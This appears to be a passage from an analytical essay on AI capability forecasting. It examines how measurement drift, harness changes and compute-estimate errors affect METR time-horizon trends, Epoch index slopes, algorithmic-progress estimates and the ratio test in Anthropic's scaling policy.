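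In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including one that gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate line from other models, with its own level and slope. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The two separate lines predicted best on METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

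Epoch AI also filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress, and its conclusions held. But the method can't exclude gradual drift, because the later readings that test the curve come from the same benchmarks as the earlier ones. A curve that captures the drift therefore predicts them well.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Perhaps progress sped up mainly on work that programs can check, as Epoch AI suspects. The evidence is thin, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

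### Seven months or four

The current dispute about METR's series is whether its doubling time has really shortened from about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, to about four. Metavert gives METR's recent fit as 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. That is about 2.8 doublings a year, 1.1 more than the 1.7 implied by a seven-month doubling time.

By the formula, an uncorrected step at the midpoint of a three-year record would have to be 1.1 × 3/1.5 = 2.2 doublings to produce this, which would make every later model's horizon more than four times too long. Nothing that METR or its critics have found is nearly that large. METR's March 2026 correction moved horizons by at most 0.32 doublings, and its comparison of harnesses found no clear advantage for the commercial ones.

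The change of task suite in January 2026 is a better candidate for explaining the speed-up, since the new suite appeared to stretch the scale by a fifth, but the speed-up was visible before then. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, all based on the old suite.

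The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is much weaker than the comparison with the long-run trend. The 2025 figure covered less than eight months, and over that period a step of 0.3 doublings at the midpoint would turn a 185-day doubling time into 135 days. One favourable choice of harness for the middle models of the year could have produced a step that large. Forecasters should therefore put little weight on year-to-year changes in pace, and more on the difference between the years before 2024 and the years since.

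Drift is harder to dismiss. To account for the whole difference, it would have to add 1.1 doublings every year, which amounts to a tenfold overstatement after three years. That seems too much, but a third as much drift is quite possible if developers train heavily on tasks like METR's. Removing a drift of 0.4 doublings a year would lengthen the doubling time from 129 days to about 150.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some support for the acceleration. In one comparison, Epoch AI found that the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024. The acceleration in the index was therefore about twice as large and came six months earlier. A later Epoch AI analysis estimates that the index grows by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

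The first reasoning models scored well above the old trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, against 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. A one-time change of instrument at that date could have produced a jump, but it could not have affected the slope among later models, which all came after the change. Those scores kept rising, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 by June 2026. Measurement error could explain that rise only if a drift began at about the same time, and the training of models on automatically checked tasks did grow rapidly then.

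The index's own revisions are smaller. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 2 points in Epoch AI's earlier table, but GPT-5.2 leads by a quarter of a point in the later one. GPT-5.2's score rose 1.3 points between the two tables, which equals about five weeks of progress at the current pace. Revisions of this size matter when comparing the newest models but barely affect a two-year slope.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

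The claim that progress has recently doubled in speed is based on a newer and shorter record. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in its assessment, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

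The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores. METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

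Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters as much as the random error. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Its other explanation is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is less reliable than 1.9. Testing several developers' older models on Anthropic's private benchmarks could help show which explanation is right.

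Claude Mythos Preview complicates the estimate because it scored far above the models before it. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules that out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But adding unreleased models can also cause an inhomogeneity. If the earlier part of the record contains only released models, and the later part contains models two months before their release, the later part shows two extra months of progress.

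A one-time jump steepens a fitted trend line whether it comes from a new harness or a much larger model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's published chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster period began ten weeks after Mythos. METR's recent line rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. In a fit to the last year alone, a single jump of about 9 points midway through would raise the slope from 15 to 29. dprkay still thinks the rate has probably reached about twice the old one, but only recently, and that it was something like 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

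Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to judge from the AECI, which is good evidence of a real acceleration but only weak evidence of a doubling. METR's conclusion deserves some extra weight because its staff saw more evidence, but outsiders can't check how much.

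### A safety threshold that depends on a ratio

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at twice the "fastest sustained rate" of earlier progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

When a threshold is set at exactly 2, a small error in a trend's slope can change whether the threshold appears to have been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with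 Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Using the AECI slopes of 29 and 15 points a year, we can see how little it takes to move the ratio.

| Uncorrected change in the record | Ratio after correcting for it |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Step of +1 point in the middle of the last year | 1.8 |
| Step of +1.6 points in the middle of the baseline period | 2.1 |
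| Steady drift of +3 points a year in both periods | 2.1 |

A step of 1 or 2 points is small on this scale. dprkay thinks two unreleased models on the chart are other versions of public ones, and each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 or 1.7 points.

The last row shows that correcting for inflated scores can make acceleration look larger, contrary to a common assumption. If leaked answers add 3 points a year to both periods, the true rates are about 26 and 12, and the ratio between them is higher than the measured one. Drift makes the ratio too high only when drift grows faster than the underlying progress, as it might if developers have recently begun to train much harder on tasks that resemble the tests.

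Random error alone makes it uncertain whether the true ratio exceeds 2. If the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed with the spread that METR's upper limit of 2.8 implies, the probability is about 40%. A policy could deal with this by naming the record, the baseline dates and the curve in advance, and by acting when the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 reaches a stated level. The phrase "fastest sustained rate" specifies none of these, and estimates of the ratio range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the record, dates and curve used.

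Automation must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

### What happened to forecasters who discounted the trend

The errors described so far are mostly reasons to be cautious about steep trend lines, but forecasters who were cautious in this way have done badly. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did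 better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, by a small amount.

Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 23% by the end of 2026, but it was 53% by the end of 2025. He traces many of his mistakes to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

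Splitting the difference between two growth rates because of a suspected break can distort a forecast more than leaving the break uncorrected. The midpoint of 1.7 and 2.8 doublings a year is 2.25. If the faster rate is real, a forecast using the midpoint falls short by about 0.55 doublings after one year, compared with the 0.44 error that an uncorrected 1.5-fold harness change would cause in the earlier example.

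Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if horizons that long could still be measured.

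Todd's evidence also has measurement problems. He forecast that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In between, Epoch AI repaired the benchmark, in which 43% of the easier problems had been faulty. The 94% almost certainly comes from the repaired version, since the faults would have kept even a perfect model well below that score on the old one. Dividing Todd's 32% by the 57% of problems that were sound converts his forecast to 56% on the new scale. His forecast was therefore 38 points too low, rather than the 62 points that the uncorrected figures imply.

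The forecasts in Todd's comparison also aren't independent tests, because they all cover the same period, in which one speed-up made many forecasts wrong at once. At other times, cautious forecasts would have been more accurate. For example, ryan_greenblatt recalls that some arguments for very fast progress in early 2025 implied a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with about 2 hours and 17 minutes, nearly 2 doublings less.

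Company revenue doesn't depend on harnesses or test questions, so it could serve as a reference series. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. That is 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 doublings a year, close to METR's slopes.

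But the revenue series has the same weakness as a sea-temperature record in which buoys gradually replace ships, because its mix of sources changes. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total has risen. If OpenAI started at 10 and grew 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic started at 1 and grew tenfold, the total would grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate had changed. Revenue therefore confirms that customers are paying for fast improvement, but it is weak evidence that the improvement is accelerating.

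Naam offers contrary evidence. He estimates from the Epoch index that the longest 80% time horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company. If he is right, forecasters have both underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated practical ability. Todd's comparison can't rule this out, because most of its capability forecasts are for benchmark scores.

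### Extrapolating from an ensemble

Forecasters can carry these uncertainties into a forecast as climatologists do, with an ensemble of corrected records. They list each change that might have affected the series, with a plausible range for the size of its effect. For each version of the record, they draw one value for each change and apply it to all the readings that change affected, because separate errors for each model would cancel out. They then refit the line, extrapolate it and keep the result. After a thousand versions, the spread of the forecasts shows how much uncertainty the measurement changes add.

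Five versions are enough to show the idea. They forecast METR's 50% time horizon for February 2027, one year after Opus 4.6.

| Version of the record | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures | 12 hours | 129 days | 85 hours |
| Fast end of METR's interval | 12 hours | 104 days | 137 hours |
| Slow end of METR's interval | 12 hours | 158 days | 60 hours |
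| Corrected for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 135 days | 50 hours |
| Trend of 2019 to 2025 | 12 hours | 7 months | 39 hours |

For the fourth version, the correction of 0.65 doublings applies to roughly the last tenth of a three-year record, so the formula lowers the slope by 6 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.65/3 = 0.12 doublings a year. Most of the drop in the fourth version's forecast comes from the lower starting point. The forecasts differ by a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 doublings. The choice between the old and new trends accounts for 1.1 of those doublings and the human times account for 0.8, so a forecaster would learn most by finding out whether the faster pace is real.

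None of the five includes drift. Removing half a doubling of drift a year from METR's figures would give about 60 hours, if we start from the 12 hours measured on today's tests. Forecasters can't estimate that drift from the scores themselves, but they can give it a range, such as zero to half a doubling a year, and check whether their conclusions hold across it. For errors in the human times, they could take ranges from the variants in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

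METR could also use an ensemble to answer the question in Anthropic's policy. Instead of a single ratio, it could publish the share of versions in which progress has at least doubled in speed, along with the choices that determine whether a version shows this. Weighting the versions by how well they predicted later scores would favour those that don't correct the drift, because the later scores contain it too. The weights have to come from outside the series, from old models rerun under the new protocol and from people timed on the long tasks.

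## What does measurement drift do to forecasts based on computing power?

Forecasting by extending a trend line over time assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate. One of the main drivers has been the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow that growth. Some forecasters therefore relate capability to compute instead of dates, and then forecast how much compute developers will have.

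Forecasters measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that chips perform) and its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Software also improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress, which many researchers call algorithmic progress, as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capability. Effective compute is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A model trained on 10 times as much compute, with methods 3 times as efficient, has 30 times as much effective compute.

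If training compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by *a*, time horizons grow by

*g*(*c* + *a*) doublings a year,

where *g* is the number of doublings that each order of magnitude of effective compute brings. Forecasters take *c* from records of training runs, but nobody can observe *g* or *a* directly. Researchers work them out from capability readings, so an instrument effect in the readings ends up in one or the other.

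### Estimating the returns to compute and the progress of algorithms

To estimate *g*, researchers compare models that one developer trained in several sizes with the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. Using its own conversion from capability scores to time horizons, it finds about 2.1 doublings per order of magnitude. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found about 1.5 for Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5 family. A new harness should hardly affect such estimates, because the models in a family come out together and researchers usually run the same tests on them in the same set-up. The time horizons behind the 1.5 figure are rough, though, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ran the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does,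 and inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

Estimates of *a* cover many years, so changes of protocol can distort them more. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result as a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year, and puts its own estimate at 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year. It also finds that the gain depends on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

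*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates with halving times between 6 and 8 months. They measure different things, so they agree less than they seem to. The first is Epoch AI's figure for training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is inferred from the prices of open models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls sixfold a year, with a range of 1- to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty is about how much additional compute improves capability. The Llama 2 models gained more from each increase in compute than the Llama 3.1 models did, so the estimate is 4-fold a year based on Llama 2 and 20-fold based on Llama 3.1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports 16- to 60-fold, using Epoch AI's compute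 estimates and scores on the Artificial Analysis index. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each score. A reader's comment on the MIRI report attributes the high figure to a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

Leaked answers are especially a problem for the fixed-score method, because they let a small new model reach an old score with less training. Suppose that test scores rise by 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute, and that leaked answers add 2 points a year. The leaks would then look like 0.2 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year. Removing their effect would lower an estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress a year to 1.9-fold.

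### Crediting a new harness to compute or to algorithms

In the last section's three-year record, true horizons grew by 3 doublings a year, and a 1.5-fold harness change halfway through added 0.2925 doublings a year to the fitted slope. Suppose training compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (fourfold) over the same period.

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the readings against compute leaves the harness out of the equation. Compute and the instrument effect both rose over the three years, so the line attributes the harness's gain to compute. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the reading is *gx* + *d*, where *x* is the logarithm of compute and *d* the instrument effect, the fitted slope is

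*g* + (slope of *d* on *x*).

Compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the false gain of 0.2925 doublings a year adds 0.49 doublings per order of magnitude of compute. This raises the fitted returns to compute from 5.0 to 5.49.

Even 5.0 doublings per order of magnitude of compute overstates the effect of compute alone, because algorithms improved over the same years and the equation omits them too. Suppose comparisons within model families show that the true figure is 2. Compute then accounts for 1.2 of the 3 doublings a year, and algorithms account for the other 1.8. Dividing 1.8 by 2 gives 0.9 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year. The uncorrected readings would leave 2.09 doublings for algorithms and raise the estimate to 1.05.

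| | True readings | Uncorrected readings |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon growth (doublings a year) | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| Doublings per order of magnitude, with all progress credited to compute | 5.00 | 5.49 |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Algorithmic progress (yearly factor) | 7.9 | 11.1 |

The estimate of horizon growth is 10% too high, but that of algorithmic progress is 16% too high, because the contribution of compute is fixed and the whole error goes into the algorithmic part.

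Adding release date to the equation alongside compute doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated effect of date then includes everything that improved over time, both the algorithms and the harness. Compute also rises with date, which makes their effects hard to separate. If models' compute scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the estimated returns to compute are twice as uncertain as they would be if the same models' compute were unrelated to their release dates.

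### Forecasts of horizons and automation

If compute and algorithms keep growing at their old rates, the forecast is the same however past progress is divided between them. The division matters once compute growth slows. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers spend on experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. They fitted this model to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 and applied it to the company's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

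If algorithms also improve through human ideas that need little compute, the slowdown is milder. The table applies both assumptions to the example.

| Horizon growth (doublings a year) | Harness effect removed | Harness effect left in |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing at 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.29 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow down with it | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | 2.4 | 2.69 |

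The assumption about algorithms changes the forecast by about one doubling a year, while the harness changes it by at most 0.3 doublings. There is no reason to expect the harness effect to shrink when compute slows, although it does in the second row.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate algorithmic progress from METR's series. They divide the growth of horizons by the returns to compute, then subtract the growth of compute, and get 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. The same harness change adds 0.13 doublings a year to a seven-year record. Removing that would lower the estimate to 2.9-fold, well inside the interval.

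The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, which it calls the Automated Coder milestone. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), sets the effective compute needed for this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. If the measured horizons rise too steeply, the model underestimates the compute needed and forecasts too early a date.

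The curvature of the trend matters far more to this forecast than its slope. One of the model's 33 parameters determines whether each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A small measurement drift can look like an accelerating trend. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily, measured capability currently doubles every 4 months, and the target is 10 doublings away. Reaching it takes 40 months at a constant pace, but 32 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last. In the accelerating case, the first four doublings take 14.8 months, and a steady trend would produce 3.7 doublings in that time. Drift that added 0.3 doublings over those 15 months would therefore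 look the same as the acceleration, and random error in a single METR reading has been larger than that.

Kwa's model has 8 parameters and doesn't use time horizons, partly because of this sensitivity. In the model, software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In the median run, that share reaches 99% in 2032. Capability measurements still affect the result indirectly, because the 5-fold figure is an educated guess based on other forecasting models and on asking around.

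Subtracting the false 0.15 orders of magnitude in the earlier example from Kwa's figure for software progress would lower it from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. With the midpoints of Kwa's ranges and constant growth rates, AI needs about 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute to go from 2026's share of tasks to 99%. That takes 5.7 years at the original rate and 6.5 at the lower one, a delay of about ten months. The real model also includes a compute slowdown and the extra speed from automation, so this delay is only a rough guide.

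Errors in measuring efficiency could change some forecasts much more easily than errors in measuring horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In its model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1. The first compares the growth of AI's efficiency with the growth of research staff, and its central estimate is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The second, based on METR's horizons, measures how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still do, and its central estimate is 3.45.

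An instrument effect in METR's series would change the second answer only if correcting for it cut horizon growth from 2.8 doublings a year to 0.8, the point below which the ratio drops under 1. The efficiency ratio drops below 1 if efficiency growth is overstated by just 7%. The estimate of efficiency growth comes mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, so leaked answers could bias it directly. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, and uncertainty about horizon growth for almost none.

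### What a capability record can test in the biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report used the human brain, rather than a benchmark, to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. Cotra made several estimates, each from a different biological comparison, and combined them in a weighted average. She then forecast when developers would have that much effective compute, with a median date in the 2050s.

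Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with 3.6-fold from compute and 3.0-fold from algorithms. The forecast had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. The main source for this assumption was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. This correction for measurement drift was not based on any measurement of the drift, and it made the forecast less accurate.

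Researchers can use capability records to test how fast effective compute grows and to rule out the lowest compute thresholds for transformative AI. One of Cotra's estimates was based on the assumption that AI would only need to match what a brain does in a few seconds, but models now do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. METR's horizons are now thousands of times longer than a few seconds, so no plausible change of harness could reverse that conclusion.

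The records can't show where the remaining thresholds lie. Until AI reaches the next threshold, a series that rises smoothly with effective compute fits a threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP and one of 10³⁶ equally well. Measurement drift affects only the predicted date of reaching a threshold. Astral Codex Ten puts the remaining distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth a year. If 0.15 orders of magnitude of that yearly growth came from drift, it would take 13.6 years.

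### The compute record changes instruments too

Many training compute figures are estimates by outsiders, though forecasters often treat compute as more reliable than measures of capability. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the research group's database uses the developer's published figure if there is one. Otherwise, Epoch AI counts the operations from the model's design and training data, or multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they typically reach. It labels each entry by its 90% confidence band, which is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". GPT-4's entry is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

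Random errors in compute flatten the fitted line, because they spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their horizons. The table uses the example above, in which the correct slope is 5.0 doublings per order of magnitude and compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Every model has an independent compute error of the size shown.

| 90% band of the compute estimates | Fitted slope, 3-year record | Fitted slope, 7-year record |
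|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Factor of 31 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Errors in the compute estimates distort the slope less in a long record because the true differences in compute are much larger than the errors. In a three-year record of "likely" estimates, the errors reduce the measured slope by more than half, far more than the 10% that a new harness adds.

Switching from published compute figures to outside estimates can also cause a break. Suppose outsiders overestimate the compute of every model in the second half of the three-year record by a factor of 2. Compute then seems to grow by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.6, and estimated algorithmic progress falls from 0.90 to 0.75. This error is almost exactly as large as the one from the harness but in the opposite direction, so a forecaster who made both mistakes would get about the right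 answer by luck.

For some models, Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of scores against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. Any instrument effect in the scores therefore affects the compute estimate too. If horizon doubles twice for each tenfold increase in compute, a harness that made a model's horizon 1.5 times as long would also make its estimated compute about twice as large. Epoch AI says that researchers should leave these entries out of any analysis of how scores depend on compute, and marks them so they can be filtered out.

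The database's rules also change. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI defined the confidence labels as 90% intervals in June 2024, and in May 2025 it clarified which models count as frontier models.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering

Until about 2024, most of the compute behind a language model went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's database includes pre-training in a model's training compute but records fine-tuning, the later training of an existing model, in a separate column. As the later stages use more of the compute, a series based only on the main column covers a shrinking share of the total.

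Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that reasoning training and longer thinking raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, with little extra training compute. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o1 at its high setting is 0.51 units above GPT-4o. By that paper's returns to compute, matching this gain with a larger training run would have taken about 21 times as much compute. The usual method of estimating progress therefore attributes a 21-fold gain to algorithms, although some of it came from the extra compute that o1 uses to answer each question.

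These causes are hard to separate because, as Epoch AI notes, developers scaled up compute for answering, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. One remedy is to test each model at several effort settings. A model's training compute is the same at every setting, so differences in its scores come from the compute used in answering.

Forecasters also have to choose whether to count only the compute used in the final training run or all research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If the final runs' share at a company fell from 20% to 10% over three years, its total research compute would grow 0.1 orders of magnitude a year faster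 than the compute used in its final runs.

Converting spending to FLOP requires another guess, about how far below peak speed the chips ran. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of peak speed for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix 1 to 10%. Whitfill's compute series also comes from spending, and its makers say the conversion involves guesswork about chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used the chips.

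These choices help explain why published growth rates for compute differ so much. Kwa's model uses 2.6-fold a year, the Astral Codex Ten comparison 3.6-fold and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* 5-fold. If effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, as in the example, subtracting compute growth leaves 1.09 for algorithms at the lowest of these rates and 0.80 at the highest. The choice of compute series changes estimated algorithmic progress by about a third, twice as much as the uncorrected harness did.

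### Slopes and threshold dates

The general relation between compute and capability holds despite most of these errors. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compute grows by 4.2 orders of magnitude in seven years, and METR's horizons doubled about 12 times over a period of that length. A harness change that shifted measured horizons 1.5-fold in the middle of that period would alter the fitted slope by about 7%. Whitfill and colleagues found a nearly straight line within model families over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The relative contributions of compute and algorithms are much less certain.

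Forecast dates are more fragile, even without a compute slowdown. METR's Kwa considers the long-run slope and the date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) the most important results of the original work. The original trend put that date in 2030. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 gives April 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every 7 months, or June 2027 at the recent pace of one every 129 days.

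An error in the level of the readings also shifts the forecast date, and the shift is larger when progress is slower. If recent horizons are 0.65 doublings too long, as Barry's correction for human times suggests, models would reach the threshold about 3 months later at the recent pace, 4.5 months later at the old pace, and 9 months later if a compute slowdown halves the old pace.

The shape of the curve beyond the data can matter even more. Whitfill and his co-authors saw weak signs in their two model families that each tenfold increase in compute brings a slightly smaller gain than the last. When they allowed for this, the compute slowdown delayed a one-week horizon by 7 years instead of 2. Their evidence for diminishing returns comes mainly from the largest models, where one more reliable measurement could move the date by years.
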